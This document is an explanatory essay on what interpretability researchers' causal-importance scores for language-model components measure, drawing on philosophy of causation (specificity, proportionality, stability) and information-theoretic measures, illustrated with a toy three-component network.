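# What attribution and causal-importance scores in interpretability measure

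## Interventions, scores and the parts of a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how the internal workings of a neural network turn its input into its output. Much of the work is finding which parts of a network matter for a given behaviour, such as naming a capital city or refusing a dangerous request. Researchers change one part while the network runs and measure how much the output changes. The resulting number is called a causal-importance score, and the part is called a component. A component may be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single weight.

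A component's high score has several possible explanations. The component may do a particular job, such as looking up the capital of France. It may instead be something every answer depends on, whatever the question, or the answer may merely pass through it. The intervention itself may also have produced the effect. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what a language model consists of and what a given score measures.

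### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts which token comes next. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them.

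The adding matters, because no layer replaces what came before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. There is one stream for each token position, and at any depth it equals

residual stream = embedding + everything the earlier layers have added.

The stream does no processing of its own, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel between layers. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a component in layer 3 can affect layer 30 directly. But layers normalise the stream before they read it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so the contributions add up only if one holds fixed a scaling factor that varies with the input.

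Each layer has two stages. In the first, attention heads move information between positions. A head at one position gives a weight to each token up to that point, takes a weighted average of what it extracts from their streams, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. In "The capital of France is", a head at "is" might give most of its weight to "France" and so bring information about the country to the position where the model has to answer. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can remove one without changing the others in that layer.

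The second stage is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the layer's neurons. As a rule of thumb, heads route information, while MLP layers transform it and retrieve facts. Barez and colleagues also hedge this description, with "primarily" and "often".

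After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The difference between two logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the logit of "Paris" exceeds that of "Berlin" by 5, the model gives "Paris" about 148 times the probability of "Berlin". Interpretability researchers routinely use this logit difference because it measures how strongly the model favours one answer over a specific alternative.

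### Setting a variable and letting the rest run

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain layer causes a model's refusals. An easy test is to look for a correlation by recording the layer's activations (the numbers it produces) on many prompts and training a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from them whether the model will refuse. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about refusal, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. The correlation could also have a common cause, since an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both these activations and the refusal.

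An intervention avoids this problem. The researcher runs the model up to the chosen component, replaces its activation with another value, and lets the model compute everything downstream from that value, while everything upstream stays the same. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as do(h := h̃), in the notation of Judea Pearl's causal theory, where h is the activation and h̃ its replacement. Because the researcher, not the input, sets the value, a common cause upstream can no longer explain a change in the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, point out that "mechanistic" in its strict technical sense requires this kind of causal evidence about a network's intermediate states, though many people now use the word for any study of a model's internals.

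An experiment by Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. They trained three small transformers to pick out the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by B. A probe on the token that holds D recovered the intermediate quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96 (1 is perfect), which made it look as if the models used this method.

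Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that token with what the token would have supplied on a different problem. If the output used the quotient, a problem with a different N should have changed the answer. It never did, and neither did a different B, but a different D switched the model to the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient was in the activations, but the output used only D from that token. This may be partly because the quotient was already fairly easy to decode before any training. The result covers one route in small models built for one task, so it doesn't show how often probes mislead in large ones.

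Interventions also support only limited conclusions. In the refusal case, Joshi and colleagues would allow the conclusion that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the finding holds for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

### Four choices behind every score

In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the score of a component S on an input x is

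score(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S set to h̃).

Here M is some measure of the output. Some researchers subtract in the opposite order, which changes only the sign of the score. Computing a score requires specifying S, h̃, x and M.

The component S can be an attention head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron in an MLP layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five language models that have between 234 and 1,188 components when counted by attention heads and whole MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when counted by neurons in the MLP layers. A score for a whole MLP layer combines the effects of its thousands of neurons.

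The replacement value h̃ can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. In Millière and Buckner's example of the last option, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with a single component's activation replaced by the one from the first run, and measures how far the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris". This measures the effect of changing the country, whereas setting the same component to zero measures the effect of removing its output altogether, so the two numbers need not agree.

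Scores vary from one prompt to the next, so the average that researchers usually report depends on the inputs they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for the connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a single task, and found large variation even among prompts of the same type. They conclude that importance is "not a fixed property of the component" but depends on the sample of inputs and contrasting inputs. An average also hides how scores are distributed across prompts. A component that moves the output by 10 units on a tenth of the prompts, and not at all on the rest, gets the same average as one that moves it by 1 unit on all of them, though a researcher would describe their roles quite differently.

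Finally, the score depends on the output measure M. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer flips, so it doesn't register a component that only makes a right answer much less certain. The logit difference does register this, but it gives a score of zero to a component that raises the logits of "Paris" and "Berlin" equally, perhaps because it signals that a city should come next. The same component on the same prompt would look important if M were the probability of "Paris" alone.

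### What else a high score can mean

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such interventions the gold standard in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing components. They write that the interventions give "definitive evidence that a component is a functional driver" of the output. This is true more or less by definition if a driver is anything that changes the output when it is changed. But if a driver has to do the particular job under study, a change in the output doesn't show that the component is one, because there are at least three other possible explanations.

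A component may score highly on a task because it is an enabler, meaning that it has to be present for any output to be right but does not select which output occurs. A calculator's battery, for example, is needed for every sum but does not affect whether the answer is 7 or 8. Language models seem to have components like this. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a few "universal heads", mostly in the first or second layer, whose removal damages performance on many unrelated tasks. With one such head removed, Llama 3.1 8B gave extremely low likelihood to every option in multiple-choice tests. On one set of programming exercises, it kept writing the same prime-checking function whatever the exercise asked for. Someone who tested that head only on arithmetic would have given it a high score and might have called it an arithmetic head.

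The problem extends beyond a few odd heads. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit (the set of components that score highest) for each of six tasks, then compared how much accuracy on a task fell when they removed its own circuit and when they removed another task's. For circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers, the two drops differed by only 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. This fits the enabler explanation but does not establish it, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, and one large layer could well do separate jobs for separate tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task.

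The component could also be a relay, which carries information computed elsewhere without transforming it, like the cable between the calculator's chip and its display. Cutting the cable removes every answer, even though the cable does no arithmetic. Attention heads are obvious candidates because they mainly move information. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a broader concern in *Weight Patching*, that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from upstream, when the capability lies mainly in the weights of other components. A head that combines several signals is not a pure relay, so in practice this is probably a matter of degree.

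Unfortunately, people use "bottleneck" for both relays and enablers. Elhage and colleagues use it in the relay sense for the residual stream, because a great many neurons have to communicate through its comparatively few dimensions. Everything passes through a relay, so removing it takes away information about which answer is right. The model needs an enabler to give any answer, right or wrong, but the answer need not pass through it.

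The last rival explanation is that the effect is an artefact, which exists only because the intervention put the network into a state it would not otherwise reach or use. The downstream layers learned to handle the activations that normally reach them, so their response to very different ones may reveal little about how the network normally works. Darade and Thorat give this as their reason for not relying on removal alone. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of hidden reasoning steps in chess, takes the precaution further by applying six interventions to the same internal states, because an effect that appears under only one may be a side effect of that intervention. Agreement across several interventions makes an artefact less likely, but it does not rule out an enabler or a relay, which would show up under most of them.

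### A toy network

A very small example makes the difficulty exact. Take a network that receives two digits, a and b, each drawn independently from 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. Its task is to give their sum modulo 4, that is, the remainder when one divides the sum by 4, so that 3 and 2 give 1. It has three components:

- The selector computes (a + b) mod 4.
- The relay copies the selector's value to the output.
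- The enabler is always on, whatever the digits.

The output is the relay's value if all three components are on. If any component is off, the output is blank, which counts as a wrong answer. "Off" is separate from the digit 0, which is a valid value for the selector and the relay. All components are on in an ordinary run, so a blank appears only when someone intervenes.

The most obvious way to score each component is to switch it off and measure the network's accuracy on all sixteen pairs of digits. The intact network's accuracy is 100%. Switching off any one of the selector, the relay or the enabler reduces it to 0%, although only the selector does any addition.

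## Specificity, proportionality and stability in the philosophy of causation

Switching off the selector, the relay or the enabler blanks the toy network's output. All three are therefore causes of the output under interventionism, a theory of causation that many philosophers of science use. James Woodward set it out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Its basic condition, which McDonald quotes in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, is that C causes E if, in some background circumstances, some intervention on C alone would change E. The intervention must override whatever normally sets C and may affect E only through C. Setting an activation by hand and letting the rest of the network run is an intervention of this kind.

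The condition is easy to meet. It requires only one effective intervention in one set of circumstances, and C can be anything with at least two values, as Franklin-Hall notes in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014). When someone drops a burning cigarette in a forest and starts a fire, the oxygen in the air is also a cause, because nothing would burn without it. Yet people name the cigarette as the cause and leave out the oxygen. *Causal selection in context* (2025) uses this example to introduce a puzzle that goes back to John Stuart Mill, who held that there is no scientific ground for separating the cause of an event from its mere conditions.

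Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, keeps the same criterion for what counts as a cause and describes three ways in which causes that meet it can differ. Specificity concerns how finely a cause controls its effect, proportionality whether the description of the cause has the right amount of detail, and stability how well the relationship holds when background conditions change. All three come in degrees.

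### Specificity

A radio's on/off switch and tuning dial are both causes of what comes out of the speaker. The switch determines only whether there is any sound, while the dial's many positions bring in different stations. The dial is the more specific cause in the sense that it gives a listener much finer control over the effect.

Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, introduced the underlying idea for a different purpose, to define causation itself. In one example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's is close behind and would have broken it anyway. To explain why Suzy's throw is the cause, Lewis looks at how and when the bottle breaks as well as whether it does. If Suzy had thrown slightly earlier or used a lighter rock, the bottle would have shattered at a slightly different time or in a slightly different way. The same changes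 to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

Weber's *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (2017) quotes a definition in which C influences E if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of C would have led to alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. Lewis accepts that influence is a matter of degree. Even a distant planet pulls a little on the rock Suzy throws and so changes the shattering a little, but Suzy's throw stands out because it changes the shattering much more.

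Woodward turned influence into a way of comparing causes. One lists the possible states of C and of E, and asks which state of E would follow if an intervention put C into each of its states in turn. C has fine-grained influence on E to the extent that:

- each state of C always leads to the same state of E;
- few states of C lead to the same state of E as one another;
- most states of E follow from some state of C.

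A cause has more fine-grained influence when its mapping to the effect is closer to one-to-one or, as Weber adds, when there are more states to map. A light switch has a one-to-one mapping but little fine-grained influence, because it has only two states. Information theory provides a way to measure this influence.

Woodward also uses "specificity" to mean how close a relationship comes to one cause having one effect. Smoking is unspecific in this sense, since it causes many diseases and most of those diseases have other causes. A cause can be specific in one sense and not the other. A doorbell button has a single effect, which normally nothing else produces, but the button is either pressed or not. A thermostat dial controls the temperature finely, but it also changes the humidity and the heating bill.

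### Genes and the rest of the cell

Much of the work on specificity comes from an argument about genes. Biologists often say that genes determine which proteins a cell makes, and treat the rest of the cell as background. Developmental systems theory rejects any sharp division between genes and the other things an organism needs to develop. Its supporters object that the rest of the cell is just as necessary, a claim known as the causal parity thesis. This raises Mill's puzzle again, with DNA in place of the cigarette and the rest of the cell in place of the oxygen.

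Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, tries to solve the puzzle by asking what actually varies. To make a protein, a cell first copies a stretch of DNA into RNA, using an enzyme called RNA polymerase. Changing either the DNA or the enzyme would change the RNA, so both are causes of it. But the RNA molecules in a bacterium differ because they come from different stretches of DNA, while the enzyme stays the same. Waters therefore calls the DNA an actual difference maker and the enzyme only a potential one.

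The full definition, as Weber gives it, is relative to a population. X is *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population if X causes Y, Y actually varies there, the relationship holds across whatever else varies there, and the variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y. Two thought experiments test the last condition. Giving every member of the population the same value of X should remove all the variation in Y, and doing the same with any other variable should leave Y unchanged. A cause that accounts for only part of the variation is *an* actual difference maker.

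By this standard, the toy network's enabler is only a potential difference maker, because it is on in every ordinary run. The selector and the relay both vary with the digits, so both are actual difference makers. The distinction therefore does not separate the selector from the relay.

In animals, plants and fungi, cells cut pieces out of the RNA copy before using it, and by cutting in different places they can get several proteins from one gene. The molecules that control the cutting, called splicing agents, also vary, so they too are actual difference makers. Waters appeals to specificity to distinguish DNA from these agents. Splicing can yield several hundred proteins from some genes, whereas a stretch of DNA only 300 bases long has 4^300 possible sequences, a number with 181 digits. Many of those sequences code for the same protein, but the number of different proteins they could code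 for is still vastly more than a few hundred. Some critics take Waters to be claiming that DNA is the only specific actual difference maker, but *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* suggests that objections of this sort don't address his actual claim.

Weber is sympathetic to this defence of genes but thinks it fails. Immature red blood cells make only haemoglobin, so in a population of such cells the protein does not vary and the gene for it is not an actual difference maker. Yet biologists describe the gene's role in those cells just as they do elsewhere. Matthaei and Nirenberg's experiment, which helped to crack the genetic code, raises the same problem. They added an artificial RNA made of one repeated base to an extract of broken-up cells. No sequence varied, but the RNA still seemed to specify the protein. Waters could reply that nobody would give genes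 a special role if *all* cells were like this. That explains why biologists became interested in genes, but not what the gene does in the red blood cell.

Specificity alone has the opposite fault of admitting too many causes. Transfer RNAs are adaptor molecules that match each three-base unit of an RNA message to one of the amino acids that make up proteins. Biologists regard them as machinery, not as part of the message. But if an experimenter held the message fixed and swapped the transfer RNAs after every step, the cell could make any protein of the same length. Transfer RNAs therefore have about as much fine-grained influence on the protein as the message does. No cell does this, but interventionism allows purely hypothetical interventions, and Woodward dropped Lewis's restriction to alterations that are not too distant from the actual event.

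Weber's remedy is to count only "biologically normal" interventions, meaning changes that natural processes such as mutation could also produce and that leave the organism alive. An organism usually survives a change to one gene, but it would not survive a change to its transfer RNAs, because its cells would misread all their other messages too. Splicing agents can be changed in biologically normal ways but offer far fewer alternatives, so DNA and messenger RNA count as the most specific causes. Weber borrows a parallel in everyday reasoning from the philosophers Hitchcock and Knobe. A student who fails a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it would be odd to blame the F on the fact that no lion did.

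This gives the verdict most biologists would want, but it does so by building an idea of normal functioning into the measure, as Weber openly accepts. The verdict also depends on the range of values one considers. Paul Griffiths and colleagues argued that splicing can be more specific than DNA if one counts only the variation that actually occurs. Weber replies that the relevant range is all the variation that could normally occur. Both could be right about the biology, since they measure the same causes over different ranges. A claim that one cause is more specific than another is therefore incomplete without the range of values each cause may take.

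Even a complete claim might not settle which cause to cite. *Causal selection in context* describes experiments in which small increases in predator density changed how large tadpoles grew, so an environmental cause can be as specific as a gene. Biologists also explain Huntington's disease by a mutation, even though a person either has it or lacks it, which allows no fine control. The hardest case is phenylketonuria, an inherited disease in which the body cannot break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. Symptom severity varies finely with how much phenylalanine a patient eats and only loosely with the patient's exact mutation. Diet is therefore the more specific cause of severity, yet people still call phenylketonuria a genetic disease.

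A defender of Waters could say that the population has changed. Among patients, diet accounts for much of the difference in severity, but in the general population, where almost everyone eats phenylalanine, the mutation determines who has the disease. I think this answers part of the objection, because severity and having the disease are different effects.

*Causal selection in context* concludes that what scientists want to explain depends partly on the causes they already know how to study, so no property of the causes can by itself determine which ones scientists select.

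### Proportionality

Philosophers use specificity to compare different causes of the same effect, such as a wet road and an angry driver that both contributed to a car crash. They use proportionality to compare different descriptions of one cause, such as "the car was going 50 miles an hour" and "the car was going more than 30."

The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red, and at nothing else, sees a scarlet chip and pecks. It seems better to say that the pigeon pecked because the chip was red than because the chip was scarlet, since it would also have pecked at a crimson chip.

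Woodward's criterion requires a description of the cause to give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and to draw only distinctions that make a difference to the effect. "Scarlet or not scarlet" is inaccurate, because it implies that the pigeon would have ignored crimson. A list with a separate value for every shade is accurate, but it distinguishes scarlet from crimson, a difference that doesn't affect the pecking. "Red or not red" meets both requirements.

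Franklin-Hall objects that the criterion, taken literally, cannot determine the right level of description. Suppose the cause has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so every difference in the cause corresponds to a difference in the effect. This description satisfies the criterion as well as "red or not red" does, although it is much narrower. A similar description can be built for any effect that has a cause, by pairing the exact state that occurred with one exact state that would have prevented the effect.

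Requiring the values to cover all the possibilities would rule out scarlet and cyan, but Franklin-Hall argues that the criterion would then select causes that are described too broadly. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone offers it food, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum. The most complete description of the cause is then "red, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" as opposed to "none of these", and the revised criterion ranks it above "red". By the same reasoning, an ecologist should explain a shortage of rabbits by "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake". Ecologists don't give such explanations, which would be nearly uninformative.

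Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that a description only needs to cover mutually exclusive alternatives. A scarlet chip cannot also be beige, so a description of its colour should cover beige. But someone can tickle the pigeon whatever colour the chip is, so tickling belongs to a separate variable.

The argument for this restriction starts from the interventionist view that an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Changing only the chip's colour, to something other than red, would have prevented the pecking. "Red or not red" conveys this, but the long list does not, because making "none of these" true also requires controlling the food and the tickling. "Red" therefore conveys everything that "scarlet or cyan" does and more, while the long list omits something that "red" conveys.

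That stops the overshooting, but it doesn't yet make "red" a better explanation than the long list. Blanchard therefore adds the principle that an explanation is worse if it cites possible causes that would have made no difference on that occasion. Nobody was tickling the pigeon, so preventing tickling would have changed nothing. Blanchard calls this principle "Specificity", but it is different from specificity in the sense of fine-grained influence.

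McDonald instead constrains the variables before applying proportionality. A variable must always take at least one of its values (exhaustivity) and never more than one (exclusivity). Whether a variable meets these constraints depends on which possibilities are relevant. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan normally fails exhaustivity, because a chip could be olive green. It would pass near a factory that makes chips only in scarlet and cyan, and the chip's being scarlet would then be a proportional cause of the pecking.

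McDonald uses the same idea to defend ordinary causal claims, such as that drinking hemlock killed Socrates. McDonald argues that people who say this usually have in mind only drinking it or not drinking it, so drinking can be a proportional cause even though eating hemlock would also have killed him. "Consuming hemlock" would be the right description if the jailer could afford hemlock leaves or a hemlock drink but not both, and was bound to give Socrates one of them.

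Both replies deal with scarlet and cyan, and Blanchard's also deals with the long list. McDonald's two constraints do not obviously exclude the list, because "at least one of these" and "none of these" are mutually exclusive and together exhaustive. The list is excluded by McDonald's assumption that the values of a variable are all properties of one type that belong to one thing. This assumption is close to the extra limit on variables that Franklin-Hall says interventionism needs and lacks. Both replies also require someone to have settled what the alternatives are. This is easy with colours, but much harder when nobody yet knows which differences belong together, as with the thousands of numbers in a network's residual stream.

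The ban on irrelevant detail is also disputed. Shapiro and Sober considered a case where X = 3 and X = 22 both lead to Y = 6. It is implausible that "X was 3 or 22" explains why Y is 6 better than "X was 3" does. According to Blanchard, this led Woodward to drop the ban and require only that a description capture the pattern of dependence as fully as possible. Under this weaker requirement, "scarlet or cyan" is still worse than "red or not red", but a complete list of shades is no worse. Blanchard is not entirely convinced that Woodward needed to drop the ban. Still, the requirement to include relevant detail is better supported than the requirement to exclude everything else.

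### Stability

A causal relationship is more stable the more changes in background conditions it holds under. A red chip makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from its eyes to its brain are intact. If an experimenter stimulates those nerves directly, reproducing the signal that a red chip would have sent, the pigeon should peck even in the dark. The relationship between the signal and the pecking is therefore more stable than the one between the chip and the pecking.

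The example also shows why causes close to an effect tend to be more stable than distant ones. The chip acts through the signal, so its influence depends on every condition that the signal's influence depends on, and also on light. The nerve signal is the more stable cause even though the nerve plays no part in detecting whether the chip is red.

As with specificity, a claim about stability has to state which changes it covers. Franklin-Hall shows how to make a relationship look perfectly stable by writing the background conditions into the cause. If the cause is "a red chip, in enough light, with the nerves intact" and so on, the pigeon will peck whatever else happens, because no relevant conditions are left in the background. The pigeon is no more reliable than before, because the conditions that could fail in the background can still fail as parts of the cause.

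### What the criteria ask of a component

A network component's effect is specific if setting the component to different values produces correspondingly different outputs. A description of the component is proportional if it captures the differences that matter to the output without adding ones that don't. The effect is stable if it persists on other inputs and when other components change.

The answers can conflict, even in the toy network. Setting either the selector or the relay to 0, 1, 2 or 3 makes the output that digit, so the two are equally specific. The enabler has only two states and is less specific than either.

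The selector ties for first place on specificity but comes last on stability. Every component loses its effect if one of the others is off, but the selector also loses its effect if an experimenter holds the relay at a fixed digit. The relay keeps its effect whatever digit the selector has, and the enabler keeps its effect whatever digits the other two have.

Proportionality compares descriptions of the same cause, so it doesn't rank the components. Describing the selector as on or off is enough to explain whether the output is blank, but explaining which digit appears requires all four of its values. None of the criteria ranks the selector alone at the top, although it is the only component that does addition. Singling it out would require comparing each component's inputs with its outputs, which means examining the component's function as well as its effects.

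## Measuring causal influence in bits

A cause has fine-grained influence on an effect if its different states lead to different states of the effect. Putting a number on this requires a way to count states that takes account of how probable each one is. Information theory provides one in entropy, which measures uncertainty about a variable. For a variable E whose states e have probabilities P(e),

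H(E) = −Σ P(e) log₂ P(e).

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one occurred. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy, so a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

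I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C).

Here H(E | C) is the average entropy of E that remains once C is known. If C determines E completely, no entropy remains and the mutual information equals H(E), while if C and E are independent, the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information does not by itself measure causal influence. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) gives the example of an ice-cream shop. Warm weather increases both the shop's sales and the number of people wearing shorts, so the number of people in shorts gives 0.56 bits of information about sales. Knowing whether the shop is advertising gives only 0.41 bits, even though advertising increases sales and making people wear shorts does not.

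Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, avoid this problem by having an experimenter set the cause. They measure specificity as the mutual information between interventions on C and the effect E:

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ).

The hat means that an experimenter sets C by intervention, choosing each of its states with some probability. Shorts now score 0 bits, while advertising still scores 0.41 if the experimenter switches it on as often as the shop did.

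The simplest biological example in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* (Bourrat, 2018) is a cell copying DNA into RNA. The DNA has four possible sequences, all equally likely. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that does the copying, is present half the time. With the enzyme, each sequence produces a different RNA, and without it there is no RNA. The outcome is therefore "no RNA" with probability 1/2 and each of the four RNAs with probability 1/8, which gives an entropy of 2 bits.

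If the experimenter sets the DNA sequence, the enzyme may still be present or absent, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the sequence scores 1 bit. If the experimenter sets the enzyme, no uncertainty remains when it is absent and 2 bits remain when it is present. The average is 1 bit, so the enzyme also scores 1 bit. By this measure the sequence and the enzyme are equally specific, although the enzyme is the standard example of an unspecific cause.

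The tie depends on how many stations the dial has and how often the switch is on. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, does the same calculation for Woodward's radio, with the switch on half the time. A dial with four stations ties with the switch at 1 bit. A dial with eight stations scores 1.5 bits and one with sixteen scores 2, while the switch can never score more than 1 bit because it has only two states. If the radio is always on, the eight-station dial scores 3 bits and the switch scores 0.

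Griffiths and colleagues argue that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. The same switch can score 1 bit or 0 bits, depending on how often the experimenter turns it off. The dial's score also depends on background conditions, such as how often the radio is on.

Simoes and colleagues make the choice explicit by calling the distribution an "intervention protocol". They also define a slightly different quantity, causal information gain, which is the uncertainty about E when nobody intervenes minus the average uncertainty that remains after an intervention. Mutual information, as Calcott computes it, starts instead from the uncertainty about E across all the interventions.

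Causal information gain and mutual information can disagree. Suppose a lamp is normally red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time. One position of a switch keeps these odds, and the other reverses them. The entropy of the colour is 0.47 bits normally and in either switch position, so the causal information gain is zero, even though the switch affects the colour. The mutual information is 0.53 bits if the two positions are equally likely. Simoes and colleagues prove that a non-zero gain implies causation, but also show that a gain of zero does not rule it out.

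### Which values should count

The choice of distribution can reverse a comparison between two causes. Fruit fly cells can make 38,016 different proteins from a gene called DSCAM by cutting its RNA in different places, a process called splicing. Griffiths and colleagues compared the causes of the variation among neurons in one fly's brain. Splicing scored log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits, and DNA scored 0 because the neurons all have the same gene. In a broader comparison of about 100 vertebrate genes with about 150 splice variants each, splicing scored 7.2 bits and DNA 6.6.

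Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, welcomes the measure but disputes these comparisons. The figures are supposed to describe actual variation, yet they treat all splice variants as equally common, which is unlikely in any real population. Unequal frequencies would lower the scores, possibly by a lot. Scores based on real frequencies would also vary between populations, which makes it hard to make general comparisons between causes.

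Counting every conceivable value would bring back the transfer RNA problem, because a hypothetical splicing agent could produce far more variants than any real one. Weber therefore again counts only biologically normal changes.

On this basis DNA scores higher than splicing. Weber considers a protein of 333 amino acids and allows mutations to change any two of them. There are 333 × 332 / 2 pairs of positions and 20² ways to fill each pair, so the score is

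log₂(333 × 332 / 2 × 20²) ≈ 24.4 bits.

Allowing every possible sequence of that length would give about 1,440 bits. Splicing has no comparable set of unused variants. Enzymes can cut RNA only where it contains certain signals, so changing the enzymes while keeping the RNA fixed would probably stop the splicing.

Weber's restriction specifies which values to include but not how probable they are. The figure of 24.4 bits is based on the assumption that all the double mutants are equally likely, an assumption Weber criticises in the case of splicing. If 99% of cells had the same sequence and the other 1% were spread evenly over the double mutants, the score would be about 0.3 bits. The calculation shows that DNA has more alternatives within easy reach, not that it accounts for more of the variation that occurs.

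For a network component, influence can likewise be measured over the values it takes on ordinary inputs or over all the values a researcher could give it. A component whose activation hardly varies on ordinary inputs will score close to zero over the first range but may score highly over the second.

### How close a mapping is to one-to-one

Mutual information also leaves out part of what Woodward meant by specificity. Bourrat gives an example in which one strain of bacteria has two versions of a gene, and only one of them makes the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. Another strain has four versions, two of which give resistance. If all versions within a strain are equally likely, the mutual information between gene version and resistance is 1 bit in both strains. But switching to a different version always changes resistance in the first strain, and does so only two times out of three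 in the second.

Bourrat captures the difference with a quantity called variation of information:

VI(Ĉ; E) = H(E | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | E).

The first term is the uncertainty about the effect given the cause, and the second is the uncertainty about the cause given the effect. Both are zero only if each state of the cause goes with exactly one state of the effect. The strain with two versions scores 0 bits and the strain with four scores 1 bit, so a lower score means a more specific cause.

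Comparing two non-zero scores requires dividing each by the joint entropy H(Ĉ, E), because causes with more states tend to have a larger variation of information. In the DNA example, this gives 2/3 for the four sequences and 1/2 for the enzyme, so the enzyme's mapping is closer to one-to-one. With sixteen sequences, it gives 0.6 for the DNA and 2/3 for the enzyme, so the DNA's mapping is closer.

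Calcott points out in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes* that this departs less from mutual information than it seems to. Variation of information equals H(Ĉ, E) − I(Ĉ; E), so one minus the normalised version is I(Ĉ; E) / H(Ĉ, E), the mutual information as a share of the joint entropy.

The two philosophers disagree about whether to combine the two numbers. Bourrat calls a cause highly specific if it scores well on both. Calcott keeps them separate, because DNA offers an enormous range of outcomes but many of its sequences produce the same protein. Calcott's position seems more useful here, since a single verdict would hide which of the two properties a cause has.

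### Simple switches with complicated effects

Some causes with very few states have elaborate effects. In 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a small cluster of cells into a salamander embryo, and the embryo grew a second head. The cluster sent a simple signal that set off a process the surrounding cells could already carry out, although biologists first assumed that it sent detailed instructions. Biologists call such a cause permissive, as opposed to an instructive cause, which directs how the process goes.

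Woodward suggested that permissive causes are simply less specific than instructive ones. Calcott thinks that comparing two scores to see which is larger misses how the causes work together. The alternative is to examine how one cause changes the influence of another. In the radio with eight stations, the dial has 3 bits of control over the sound when the radio is on and none when it is off. The switch has 1 bit of control over which of these relationships holds.

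Calcott describes a permissive cause as a reliable switch in which each state leads to one definite outcome. An instructive cause has fine-grained control over what the switch does. In the embryo, the signal is permissive, while the DNA determines which complicated process the signal sets off.

Bourrat defends Woodward's simpler view and argues that permissive causes score low on both range of influence and one-to-one specificity. Calcott replies that this analysis relies on the radio analogy, and that a radio is too simple a model of an embryo because it has no counterpart to the process that the signal triggers. Calcott's question about how one cause changes another's influence suits neural networks well, whoever is right about the biology, because a component can matter by switching on other components.

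### The toy network in bits

In the toy network, the selector adds two digits modulo 4, the relay copies the result to the output, and the enabler is always on in ordinary runs. The output is blank if any of the three is off. The table gives the scores when an experimenter sets one component and leaves the others alone.

| Component | Values the experimenter uses | Mutual information | Variation of information |
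|---|---|---|---|
| Enabler | on or off, equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Enabler | always on | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Selector | 0, 1, 2 or 3, equally often | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Relay | 0, 1, 2 or 3, equally often | 2 bits | 0 bits |

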